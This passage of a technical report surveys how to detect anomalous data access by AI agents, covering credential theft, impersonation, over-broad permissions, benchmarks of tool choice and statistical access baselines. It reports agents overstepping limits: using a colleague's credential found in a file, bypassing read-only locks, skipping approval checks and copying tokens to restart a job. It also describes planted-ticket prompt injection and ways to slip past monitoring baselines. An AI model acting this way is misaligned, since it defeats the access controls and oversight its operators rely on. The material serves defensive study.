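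METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of text and produce strange errors, so neither looked unusual. Some staff couldn't see on the usage dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding the rate limit. Because the credits were free, METR had no natural spending ceiling and no way to set a limit on the key. A baseline of METR's normal use would have had to allow for swings so large that a thief's use could go unnoticed. METR has since set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys and added spending alerts where it can.

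### When someone poses as the agent's user

The METR theft was a mixed case until the attacker had the key. The agent was running on its own machine and answering someone who had come in through its user's usual channel. Because the sign-in check was off, the agent had no reliable way to tell that this person was a stranger.

The same could happen at the shop if the support agent takes requests from staff in the company chat and recognises the shift manager by her display name. An attacker who gets into the chat could change his display name to hers and ask for the payment records of forty customers. The agent would fetch them and post them in the conversation. The attacker would not need the agent's token, and the payment system would record the usual account, address and client.

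In the payment log, an attack that uses stolen credentials looks like indirect prompt injection. But the request comes through the channel where the agent expects requests, so a filter that looks for instructions in tickets and emails would not examine it. Separating instructions more clearly from retrieved data wouldn't help either.

The chat system's records are a better place to look, since they may show that the message came from a different account number or from a device the manager has never used. The shop can prevent the simplest version of the attack, a copied display name, by having the agent check the account number instead. If the agent used the requester's own token rather than a shared one, copying the name would not give the attacker the manager's permissions. Neither measure works against someone who has taken over the manager's account.

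### Binding a credential to a key or a machine

To obtain one of the proof-of-possession tokens that Otsuka and colleagues describe, an agent proves that it holds a private key, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short statement that typically includes the address it is calling, the time and a number it has not used before. The receiving system checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce the signature, and a copied signature is of little use because it works for only one request and soon expires.

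But the private key can also be copied. If the agent keeps it in the same configuration file as the token, whoever copies the file gets both. Hardware binding prevents this by creating the key inside a security chip that signs on request but doesn't release the key. A developer can't accidentally upload such a key to GitHub. If the service principal accepted only keys held in hardware, a leak like the one in the five-minute Azure case wouldn't let the finder sign in.

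An attacker who controls the machine can still have the chip sign requests while that access lasts. The intruder at METR had a login on the server and could have sent requests from there, even if the API key had worked nowhere else. But they would then have lost access when METR shut the server down, and couldn't have sold the key.

Binding Salesloft's tokens to hardware would have made them useless on the Amazon and DigitalOcean servers the attacker used to reach Cloudflare's data. But an attacker who could run programs on Salesloft's own servers might have made the same queries from there, and the source address would have looked normal.

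Cloudflare recommends session binding for connections between companies, along with limits on the network addresses that may use them. An address limit is a cruder form of the same protection and is difficult to maintain for an agent whose address changes. Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. This makes old secrets in a project's history useless, but a newly stolen secret may still work for days. The attacker exported Cloudflare's cases less than five days after first signing in, and the Azure attacker needed five minutes.

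None of these measures stops the planted-ticket attack from the previous section, because the support agent makes those calls from its own machine and signs them with its own key. The signature proves that the request came from the holder of the key, but not why the agent made it, and the same is true when a false shift manager asked for the data. Binding limits prompt injection only when the attacker uses the planted text to steal the credential itself, as could have happened with the flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code. The agent could still reveal its token, but the attacker couldn't use it on another machine.

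## Misconfiguration and overreach without an attacker

An agent can access more data than its tasks require even when nobody has stolen its credential or planted text in what it reads. Sometimes the operator has granted it too much access. In other cases, the agent chooses to use broader access than the task requires, usually within its permissions but occasionally with someone else's credential.

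### How an agent ends up with too much access

AI agents often end up with excess access because a team took a shortcut. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives a new agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. This requires write access, so the team grants a second broad role instead of redesigning the first. Teams also give an agent an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never reduce it. Microsoft presents these as common patterns and doesn't name a company where they happened.

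Another shortcut is to connect the agent using an employee's personal access token, a key that carries the permissions of the person who created it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If a developer at the online shop connects the support agent to the file store with her own token, the agent can open every folder she can, including those unrelated to customers. The file store's log then records both her reads and the agent's under her name.

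Sometimes a permission is for the right kind of data but covers too many records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user making the request. The bot's permission lacks a row-level rule, which would restrict the records it covers. Microsoft describes an MCP server that takes a customer number and a region from the agent's token and filters its data by them. An agent whose token names customer 178 in the USA can see only that customer's stocks, whatever the model requests. The shop could issue the agent a token for customer 4417 along with her ticket. An agent following instructions in a planted ticket to fetch forty other customers' payments would then get none of them.

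Default settings can give an agent more access than anyone intended. In Microsoft's Entra directory, Conditional Access policies control which sign-ins succeed. According to Microsoft, if a company has no policy blocking unapproved agents, every token request its agents make is allowed. A policy for agent identities also doesn't cover the separate user accounts that some agents have, so an agent blocked under its own identity may still get access through its user account. Similarly, an agent connected to an MCP server for one tool may get access to all the server's other tools.

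Shared accounts combine the permissions of several agents. If the support agent and the finance department's reporting agent use one service account, each agent also has the other's permissions. The reporting agent reads thousands of payments at the end of every month, so a baseline for the account has to treat reads of that size as normal, even when the support agent makes them. Microsoft adds that access is slow to revoke when secrets are shared.

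Excess permissions are common in ordinary automation. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that run automatically when code changes, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Agents' permissions are unlikely to match their needs more closely, since those needs are harder to predict. Asking people to approve each action may not help much. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, although many of those requests may have been reasonable.

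METR's open dashboard, described in the previous section, was a configuration failure that METR itself reported. An attacker exploited the mistake only later.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even with well-planned permissions, an agent can often do a task in several ways, some of which use more authority than others. To measure how agents choose, Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) built ToolPrivBench, the test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios mentioned earlier. Each scenario contains a user's request and six simulated tools, three standard and three with higher privilege. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own, because choosing a higher-privilege tool would be sensible if the standard ones couldn't do the job.

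The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

The scenarios cover coding, infrastructure, business, databases, education, government, healthcare and media. They also cover five risk patterns, for which two of the eleven tested models had these rates of over-privileged choice:

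| Risk pattern | What the more powerful tool does | Scenarios | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | Uses administrator rights for an ordinary action | 139 | 14.4% | 42.4% |
| Safety bypass | Skips validation or approval | 116 | 5.2% | 45.7% |
| Scope expansion | Affects more users or systems than the task concerns | 99 | 2.0% | 13.1% |
| Data over-exposure | Retrieves or reveals more data than the task needs | 99 | 10.1% | 31.3% |
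| Temporal persistence | Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 91 | 16.5% | 27.5% |

Across all scenarios, the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the data over-exposure scenarios, which are the most relevant to anomalous reads, rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors had a large effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 picked a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one standard tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one scenario, a user asks a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returns a message that it is briefly unreachable and that the agent should retry. The agent instead calls an administrator's tool that skips the enrolment checks.

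Because every standard tool fails once, the benchmark's rates don't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* repeated the benchmark with eight models in October 2026 and also ran three small ones without the errors. Without them, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6% when tools failed. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a rate of 12.9% in both cases. Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9% for it, so a single model's results can depend heavily on how researchers run it.

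### Training and labels

Yang and colleagues first tried an existing kind of safety training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It worked for that purpose but did little to reduce over-privileged tool choices. The rate of such choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

They then trained three small Qwen models to stay with standard tools. The training used worked examples, followed by simulated scenarios that gave the highest reward for finishing with standard tools and a penalty for switching too early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general knowledge and mathematics. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. But the training scenarios used the same failure pattern as the test, in which a standard tool fails once and then works. A model could have simply learned to call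 a tool twice, which would help less when a real tool stays down for an hour.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tested this by adding a label to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The agent could ignore the labels, but they still reduced the over-privileged rate on every model that had much room to improve. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead produced no reduction, so the effect depended on the information about privilege and not just on the extra text.

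Much of this improvement was only a delay in using higher-privilege tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B often tried each standard tool once, got three errors, and then used the higher-privilege tool anyway. The benchmark doesn't count that as over-privileged, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18.0% but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Labels reduced the second figure to 76.5% for Kimi K2.5 but raised it from 62.9% to 71.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

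Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors had a larger effect. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. That is a worthwhile gain for a few lines of text, but the model still used a higher-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so an operator who needs to rule out such use would have to remove the tool.

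### Using credentials found nearby

Removing a tool doesn't help if the agent finds somebody else's credential. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, quote a related case from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had asked the agent only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. OpenAI found such cases by monitoring its own internal use, which outside researchers can't examine.

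The other evidence comes from constructed tests. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had a language model continue it by playing both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload its code and propose the change to the project. The service rejects the agent's credential, but a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file that nobody has mentioned.

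Each of the three tested models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. In one session its reasoning included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts." It then proposed the change under the colleague's name. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the proposal. In some sessions the agent never came across the credential, so the rate among sessions where it did must be higher.

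A second scenario tested how agents respond to a refusal. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only, and the models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. They often treated it as a fault to repair, which is not unreasonable when nobody has explained why the file is locked. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited changes to read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions.

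An agent may also spread credentials without using them to sign in. *SNARE* (2026), another set of constructed tests, includes a harmless task in which the agent copies production credentials from a settings file in its working folder into the files it creates, so anyone who receives those files also receives the credentials.

If the shop's support agent used a colleague's credential to read payments, the payment log would record the reads under the colleague's account. A baseline for the agent's account would miss those reads, though it might flag the rejected request that came before them. A baseline for the colleague's account might catch an unfamiliar client or address, as it might with a stolen token, so an investigator could easily spend a day looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

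### What a baseline learns from excess access

A learned baseline counts excess access as normal if the excess was already present while the baseline was being learned. Suppose the shop's file store search has covered the personnel folder since the day the support agent started, and about two searches a day return a personnel file. After three months, the baseline contains about 180 of these reads, so the next one matches it and raises no alarm.

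If an administrator makes the same error in the fourth month, adding the personnel folder to the search after the baseline has been learned, the agent's first read of the folder is new and the baseline can flag it. Timing also matters for tool choice. If the orders tool fails every week and the agent falls back on a query tool that covers the whole database, a baseline learned during those weeks will treat the fallback as routine.

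To find errors that were there from the start, a security team can compare two of the three scopes directly. Subtracting the observed scope from the granted scope leaves the permissions the agent has never used. Subtracting the needed scope from the observed scope leaves the access it has used without needing it. These comparisons find different errors:

| Error | Learned baseline | Granted minus observed | Observed minus needed |
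|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission, never used | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Excess permission, used since the first day | Counts it as normal | Misses it | Finds it |
| Excess permission, added later and then used | Can flag the first use | Finds it only before the first use | Finds it |

The first subtraction, permissions granted minus permissions used, is the easier one and an old method. *Ajar* (2026) traces it to Stowaway, a 2011 tool that compared the permissions Android apps requested with the calls they made, and found that a large fraction requested more than they needed. An agent has no fixed code to analyse this way, so the team has only the log of what it happened to do.

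An unused permission may still be necessary. The support agent reads a year of refunds only for the December audit, so a review in October would list that permission as unused, and removing it would make the audit fail. The agent's owner has to decide whether each listed permission is still needed. Reviewing records from a longer period leads to fewer wrong suggestions for removal.

The level of detail at which the shop records scope matters here too. If it records scope by table, the payments table counts as used, and the comparison doesn't reveal that the row-level rule is missing. If it records scope by customer, an agent that reads at most sixty customers a day will have read at most 5,400 of the 200,000 customers in three months. More than 97% of its access to payments would appear unused, and the list would be useless for deciding what to remove. The useful description is "customers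 with an open ticket", but someone has to think of that category before the shop can record scope by it.

On a shared account, the subtraction shows only the permissions that none of the agents has used, so one that the reporting agent uses daily would not appear as excess for the support agent. The permissions on record can also differ from what the system allows in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some systems check permissions only at start-up, so an agent can keep access based on an outdated decision. *Ajar* more directly tests defences that decide which tool calls to allow, by presenting them with calls the agent didn't make and recording which ones they would let through. The shop could run a similar test by using a test account to request a personnel file as the support agent.

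The second subtraction requires a description of what the agent's tasks need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working this out from each task's text, the agent's role and the company's policies, and granting only the permissions the task needs. This would prevent many standing errors instead of finding them afterwards. But at the shop, the task's text is a customer's ticket, so an attacker could use a ticket to influence the agent's permissions. The role and policies would have to set limits that no ticket can change.

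## Building a baseline from records of past access

The simplest learned baseline is a table of counts. A security team counts what an agent has read over some past period, then scores each new read by how rare it would have been in that period. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to get a usable log and to keep the counts current as the agent's work changes.

### What a log line has to hold

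The payment log shown earlier contains the account, the tool, the customer number and the number of records. To reveal most of the changes described so far, each line needs eight fields:

| Field | Example | What can go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent | One agent doing another's work |
| Person acted for | The shift manager, or nobody | An impostor making requests in the staff chat |
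| Task | Ticket 8790 | Reads that belong to no ticket, or to another customer's |
| Tool | payments.list | A tool the agent has never used |
| Object | Payments of customer 4417 | Data the agent has never read |
| Rows returned | 2 | Bulk copying |
| Destination | The address of an outgoing email | Data going to a stranger |
| Source | 198.51.100.7 | A stolen token in use on another computer |

Detectors for ordinary databases have mostly used the tool and object fields. Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)*, sort the evidence into the form of a query, the data it returns, and its context, such as the time and the user. They found few methods that rely purely on returned data or context. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats* adds that existing real-time detectors could notice unusual tables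 and columns, but not an increase in the amount of data returned or a change in how often a user accessed the data, either of which can be a sign of theft.

When agents share an account, the agent field can't be used to tell their reads apart. If the support agent also uses its own token for every staff request, the payment log doesn't record which staff member made the request either.

MCP doesn't fill these gaps. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, note that its specification doesn't require an audit log of tool calls, so whether a call is logged depends on whoever built or configured the software at either end. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, write that the network tools companies use to spot outgoing data often don't inspect the contents of MCP messages. They also warn that an AI application serving several users may share one context between their sessions,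 so one person's data could reach another without any new read that a log would record.

### Actions that leave no line

A company that logs every tool call can still miss some of what an agent does. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from calling a remote tool to adding a job to the computer's scheduler. It also shows which of these paths a control, meaning software that allows or refuses actions, would check depending on where it is placed. A control typically records each decision it makes, but it has no record of actions that don't pass through it.

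| Where the control sits | Paths it checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its remote tools | 1 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 | The full content of each request |
| Permission step in the agent's own software | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths, network addresses and related processes |

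Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel. They include scheduled jobs, programs that keep running after a tool call ends, and files that a built-in tool opens directly. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example of direct access. If such a tool opened a system file containing the agent's API key, as in the flaw Microsoft found, a gateway would not log the access. Combining a gateway with the agent's own permission step doesn't help, because the five paths bypass both.

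A control in the kernel covers more paths, but it can't identify the tool or session behind an action, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. A security team could see that some process opened a file but would struggle to connect that to a ticket.

Most of these numbers come from analysis, but Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 test actions covering four of the 15 paths, and the results matched their predictions for those paths. The figure of 13 for the kernel is an upper limit. The one kernel product they ran checked only seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls, because it didn't monitor the parts of the kernel those calls used.

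The system that holds company data is a better place to record reads of it. The payment system can log every request it answers, however the request left the agent's computer. It usually lacks the ticket number, but the agent's own trace can supply that.

Gateways are the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, routes registered tools through a gateway that applies the company's policies to each call. This check doesn't use a learned baseline, but a gateway's decision records could provide the data for one.

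The shop should also store its logs where the agent's account can't change them. Srivastava, Atre and colleagues (2019) note in *Verity* that an attacker with administrator rights can alter logs to remove the evidence, and an agent given an administrator role as a shortcut may have the same power.

### Baselines for database users

Researchers began building access baselines for databases in the 1990s to catch employees who misused valid permissions. *DEMIDS* (Chung, Gertz and Levitt, 1999) assumes that each user works with a limited part of a database, called the user's working scope. The program searches the audit log for combinations of columns and values that often occur together. It favours columns that are close in the database's structure, such as columns in the same table.

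In an example from Chung and colleagues, a bank teller normally only enters transactions. If he starts looking up customers' credit card numbers, the new combination of columns stands out. If he instead transfers other people's money to his own account, the columns are the same as always, but his account number appears unusually often. Their program finds this pattern only if he makes such transfers frequently or the security officer lowers its threshold. Chung and colleagues evaluated the program only on artificial data and gave no detection rates.

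A database can have too many users to profile each one separately. Bertino, Kamra and colleagues (2005), in *Intrusion Detection in RBAC-administered Databases*, therefore built one profile per role. They describe a hospital clerk who usually looks up the addresses of patients due a bill and then suddenly retrieves every patient's address. They say the method needs well-defined rules about who uses what, because it isn't clear what an anomaly would be if users read any part of the database at random. Among AI agents, a support agent probably meets this condition better than a general research assistant does.

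Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Access Patterns in Relational Databases*, developed the role profiles further. For each role, their program counts how often queries use each command, table and column. For each new query, it estimates how probable each of the query's features would be under each role, then multiplies these probabilities together and by the role's share of all queries. The program predicts the role with the highest product and raises an alarm if the user signed in under a different one. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes because it treats the features as independent even though they usually aren't.

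Multiplying creates a problem when a role has never used a table. Its estimated probability is zero, which makes the whole product zero however well everything else fits. Kamra and colleagues avoid this by mixing in the behaviour of all roles:

`p = (uses by this role + m × share of uses across all roles) / (all queries by this role + m)`

The constant m, which was set to 100, determines how much weight the general behaviour gets. A table that is new to a role has a low probability if it is common elsewhere, and a lower one if almost nobody uses it.

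They tested the method on 8,368 queries to a real database with 130 tables. The data contained no information about people's roles, so they treated the eight applications that sent the queries as roles. They tried three levels of detail:

| What the profile records | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of tables and columns | 97.4% | 19.2% |
| Which tables, and how many columns of each | 97.6% | 17.1% |
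| Which tables and which columns | 97.6% | 17.9% |

The 17.1% false alarm rate alone would make this version hard to use, because an agent that makes 20,000 reads a month would trigger more than 3,400 false alarms. Recording exact columns didn't reduce the rate, and Kamra and colleagues suspect that the large number of features may have contributed to it.

The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers created anomalous queries by changing the role label on normal ones. The test therefore measured how well the program can tell one application from another. It didn't cover a thief with the support agent's token, who may read exactly the tables the support agent reads. The method also has trouble when a query reads a table that no role has used before, because past records don't show which role is likely to have made it.

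Kamra and colleagues also tried measuring how far a query lies from the centre of a group of similar queries. This worked poorly on the relabelled queries, which were normal for someone, and better on random ones. Comparing roles and measuring rarity therefore detect different anomalies, and a measure of rarity is needed to detect an agent following a planted instruction to open a table that no agent uses.

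### Scoring a month of reads

Measuring how rare a read is starts with deciding whose reads to count together. Kamra and colleagues warn that individual profiles fit very active users too closely, causing false alarms, and are too general for users who make few queries, causing missed attacks. If the shop runs ten identical copies of its support agent, it can reasonably count them as one role. A company with forty coding agents could group those that work on similar projects. A group provides more data than one agent, but an attacker can then use one agent to read what only the others normally read without those reads looking rare.

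Suppose the shop treats its support agent as one unit and counts 20,000 reads over 30 days. Payments are part of the orders table. The agent has never read six of the database's ten tables, including one that holds API keys.

The shop estimates each table's probability by adding one to its count, a simpler fix for the zero problem:

`p = (reads of the table + 1) / (all reads + number of tables)`

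It then converts the probability p into surprisal, −log₂(p), measured in bits. Each additional bit means the read is half as likely.

| Table | Reads in 30 days | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 12,000 | 0.7 bits |
| Orders | 6,000 | 1.7 bits |
| Customers | 1,990 | 3.3 bits |
| Refunds | 10 | 10.8 bits |
| API keys | 0 | 14.3 bits |

A threshold of 10 bits would flag the agent's refund reads, even though it makes about ten a month as part of its job. A threshold of 12 bits would allow them and flag only reads of tables that were read three or fewer times in the month.

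Adding one gives all six unread tables the same score. With the formula from Kamra and colleagues, the shop could distinguish between them by including its other agents' reads. If a product table that the support agent had never opened accounted for 10% of reads across all agents, the support agent's first read of it would score about 11 bits. If the key table accounted for 0.1% of reads, the support agent's first read of it would score 17.6 bits.

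A shared account can make this score useless. Suppose a script that replaces old keys uses the support agent's account and reads the key table 30 times a day. The account then has 900 reads of that table for the month, so the support agent's first read of the keys scores only 4.5 bits, little more than a routine look at a customer record.

The count of reads doesn't reflect how many rows each read returned, so the shop needs a second score. The median task returns 60 rows. To measure the usual spread, the shop takes each task's distance from 60 and finds the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), here 15 rows. The score for a new task, called a robust z-score, is:

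`z = 0.6745 × (rows − median) / MAD`

For normally distributed data, the factor 0.6745 makes z roughly equal to the number of standard deviations from the median. A task that returns 900 rows has a z of 0.6745 × 840 / 15, or about 38.

Kamra and colleagues used the same formula for distances between queries, with an alarm threshold of 1.5 chosen by experiment. At the shop, that threshold would flag every task above 93 rows. If row counts follow a normal curve, that is about one task in 15, or four a day at sixty tickets. A threshold of 5 allows about 170 rows and would rarely flag ordinary work, but an attacker could take more than a hundred extra rows per ticket without an alarm. The formula fails if more than half of all tasks return the same number of rows, because the MAD is then zero. When the MAD of their distances was zero, Kamra and colleagues switched to the mean plus two standard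 deviations.

The shop could score other fields, such as the source address and the hour, the same way it scores tables, and add up the bits of surprisal. Adding surprisals is the same as multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the fields are independent. If the shop moves a nightly job to a new server, the hour and the address change together, and the sum counts one harmless change twice.

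Narayan and colleagues propose a longer list of 20 numbers per call, covering the kind of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the time since the last call, and whether a call passes on data from an earlier one. They haven't built the system yet. With the shop's two scores, by contrast, an investigator can see at once why a read was unusual. Khan and colleagues argue for human-readable profiles for the same reason.

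### Three intrusions

With thresholds of 12 bits for the table and 5 for the volume, the baseline gives these results for three attacks:

| Attack | Table score | Volume score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted ticket makes the agent read five rows of the key table | 14.3 bits | 0.2 | Yes, for the table |
| A thief uses the agent's token to export 900 rows of orders | 1.7 bits | 38 | Yes, for the volume |
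| A planted ticket makes the agent email one customer's record to a stranger | 3.3 bits | About 0 | No |

The shop needs both scores even for the two attacks it catches, because reading the key table adds only five rows to an ordinary task, and the thief reads one of the agent's most familiar tables.

The thief's export isn't tied to a ticket, so the shop can't compute rows per task for it and has to group the reads by connection or by hour. If the log has a task field, the missing ticket number is better evidence than the number of rows read. Without that field, the thief can avoid the alarm by opening 15 connections and taking 60 rows through each. The shop could also score the daily total, which would rise from roughly 3,600 rows to 4,500, but this helps only if the total is fairly steady from day to day.

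The emailed customer record passes because it matches the profile on everything the shop measures. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a general limit of systems that profile users, which don't detect misuse that fits the profile.

The shop could add the destination to the baseline by recording whether each email goes to either the customer whose record the agent read or a colleague. This is more useful than recording the address itself, because nearly every customer's address is new and an alarm for new addresses would go off all day. If all 1,800 emails in the month went to one of these recipients, the first exception scores 10.8 bits. That is below the threshold for tables, so the field needs its own threshold.

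This new field would also catch an attacker who opens a ticket and receives another customer's record in the reply. However, someone had to think of the field first, and the shop can compute it only if the payment and email logs share a task number. A rule about the order of calls, such as a customer read followed by an email, wouldn't be enough because the agent makes those calls in that order on every ticket.

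### New agents, new tasks and new models

A new agent has no access history. At about 670 reads a day, even a table it has never read scores only 9.4 bits after the first day, because a small sample can't show that an event is very rare. The 12-bit threshold can't trigger until the agent has made more than 4,086 reads, which takes until the seventh day. The shop could start with a lower threshold, but then many first reads of legitimate tables would trigger alarms. It could also use counts from similar agents, as the formula with m allows.

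The learning period has to be long enough to include the agent's less frequent jobs. Chung and colleagues suggest covering weekday office hours and the first and last few days of a month, or only a few days for users with stable, well-defined jobs. Thirty days would miss the annual refund audit, so the shop needs either more than a year of records or a note that the audit is coming. Kamra and colleagues describe a separate response stage, in which an administrator can suspend alarms while a user deals with an emergency. Suspending alarms would work for the audit too, but a theft during the audit would then raise no alarm either.

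When an agent's job changes, the shop has to decide which new reads may enter the baseline. Suppose the shop starts offering warranties and the agent's first read of the warranty table scores 14.3 bits. In the design by Kamra and colleagues, queries that pass the check update the profile immediately. If flagged reads never enter the baseline, the warranty table will keep causing an alarm on every ticket, but adding them automatically would also let in an attacker's reads. The sensible solution is for the agent's owner to approve the new table, after which the counts will soon reflect its use. Bertino and colleagues update their profiles periodically to keep false alarms down, but Khan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that existing approaches generally didn't allow for regular updates.

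A gradual change can also go undetected when the baseline is updated regularly. An attacker who raises the number of rows a little each week stays close to the latest median, and each accepted task makes the next one look more normal. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each month with a fixed older period that somebody has reviewed.

Replacing an AI agent's language model can change its behaviour even if its job and permissions stay the same. The models in ToolPrivBench differed widely in which tools they chose for the same requests, so a new model is likely to change the mix of reads. If the new model opens a customer's full order history on every ticket and the typical task grows from 60 rows to 180, an ordinary task scores 5.4 and triggers the volume alarm. A change to the agent's instructions or a tool's description would have the same effect.

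The log should therefore include the model version and the version of its instructions. Before switching to a new model version, the shop could run it on old tickets in a test copy of the database and build a provisional baseline from the results. This would also show whether the extra reads are necessary or the new version is just less careful.

This work has to be done for every agent. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) list insider-threat detection, the field that produced these methods, among the defences held back because they need human effort and because their solutions suit only one case. They suggest that AI agents could do much of this work, though an agent that approves changes to a baseline would itself be worth attacking.

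### An attacker in the learning period

Chung et al. and Kamra et al. both assume that nobody misused the database while the program was learning. At the shop, four reads of the key table during the month would be enough to lower the table's score from 14.3 bits to just under 12, so the baseline would let a fifth read pass.

An attacker could make those four reads in the agent's first six days, when the threshold can't trigger, and the reads would enter the baseline as normal. Narayan and colleagues describe a similar stage in MCP attacks, in which the attacker first builds up a record of harmless-looking calls.

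Kamra and colleagues describe the standard precaution of removing outliers from the records before learning. They didn't do this in their own experiments, and they note that it may miss some malicious queries and remove some legitimate ones. If the shop left tables with fewer than 20 reads out of the baseline, it would exclude the four key reads but also the ten refund reads, and legitimate refund work would then cause alarms.

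With only ten tables, it's better for a person to check the list. Refunds and API keys are the only tables with between one and 20 reads, and anyone who knows the agent's job can see which one doesn't belong. Checking by hand is impractical for a coding agent that opens thousands of files, unless the team first groups the files into categories such as source code, tests and credentials.

The volume score is harder to corrupt because it uses medians. Suppose a thief made 100 exports of 900 rows during the month, alongside 1,800 ordinary tasks whose row counts follow a normal curve. If the shop used the mean and standard deviation, these exports would inflate both, and the next 900-row export would score about 4, below the threshold of 5. With the median and MAD, it would still score about 35. But medians don't protect against excess access that occurs in most tasks, as it would if the agent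 had opened full order histories on every ticket since its first day.

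## Checking the order of an agent's tool calls

The shop's support agent normally reads a ticket, looks up the order and payments, emails the customer and stops. Suppose that after reading a planted ticket, it does all of this, then reads another customer's payment record and sends a second email. It has used only familiar tools and read few rows, so a baseline of counts raises no alarm. Checking the order of calls could flag the sequence, because in 1,800 tickets the agent has never read payments after sending its reply.

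The shop could catch this by counting how often each call follows another, but this works only when an attack changes the usual order of calls. The planted text could instead tell the agent to read the second record before it replies, which would look normal because the agent often makes several lookups in a row. Counting pairs of calls also causes false alarms when an agent can do the same job in several orders.

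### Learning a workflow from logs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns an agent's workflow while allowing for harmless changes of order. One example in the paper is an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It calls a tool that lists valid symptom keywords, then one that recommends departments for the patient's symptoms. Finally, it fetches a visit checklist from each recommended department. Each of the 18 departments has its own checklist tool.

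TraceAegis works from gateway logs. It uses each call's input, output and position in the run, and doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

The program first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the level matching its earliest position in any past run, so the keyword tool starts at the first level and the recommendation tool at the second. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent calls both the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools, in either order. Each has therefore come third in some run, so both start at the third level. The program then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all past runs.

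Next, it cuts each run into units that contain one tool per level. The run for this patient becomes two units, (keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics) and (keywords, recommendation, psychiatry). If the agent calls psychiatry first, the run produces the same two units, so the different order doesn't look new.

A language model then uses the inputs and outputs to write a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges the rules of units that have the same tools in the same order. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule covers both complaints. The model drops conditions that appear in only a few of the merged rules.

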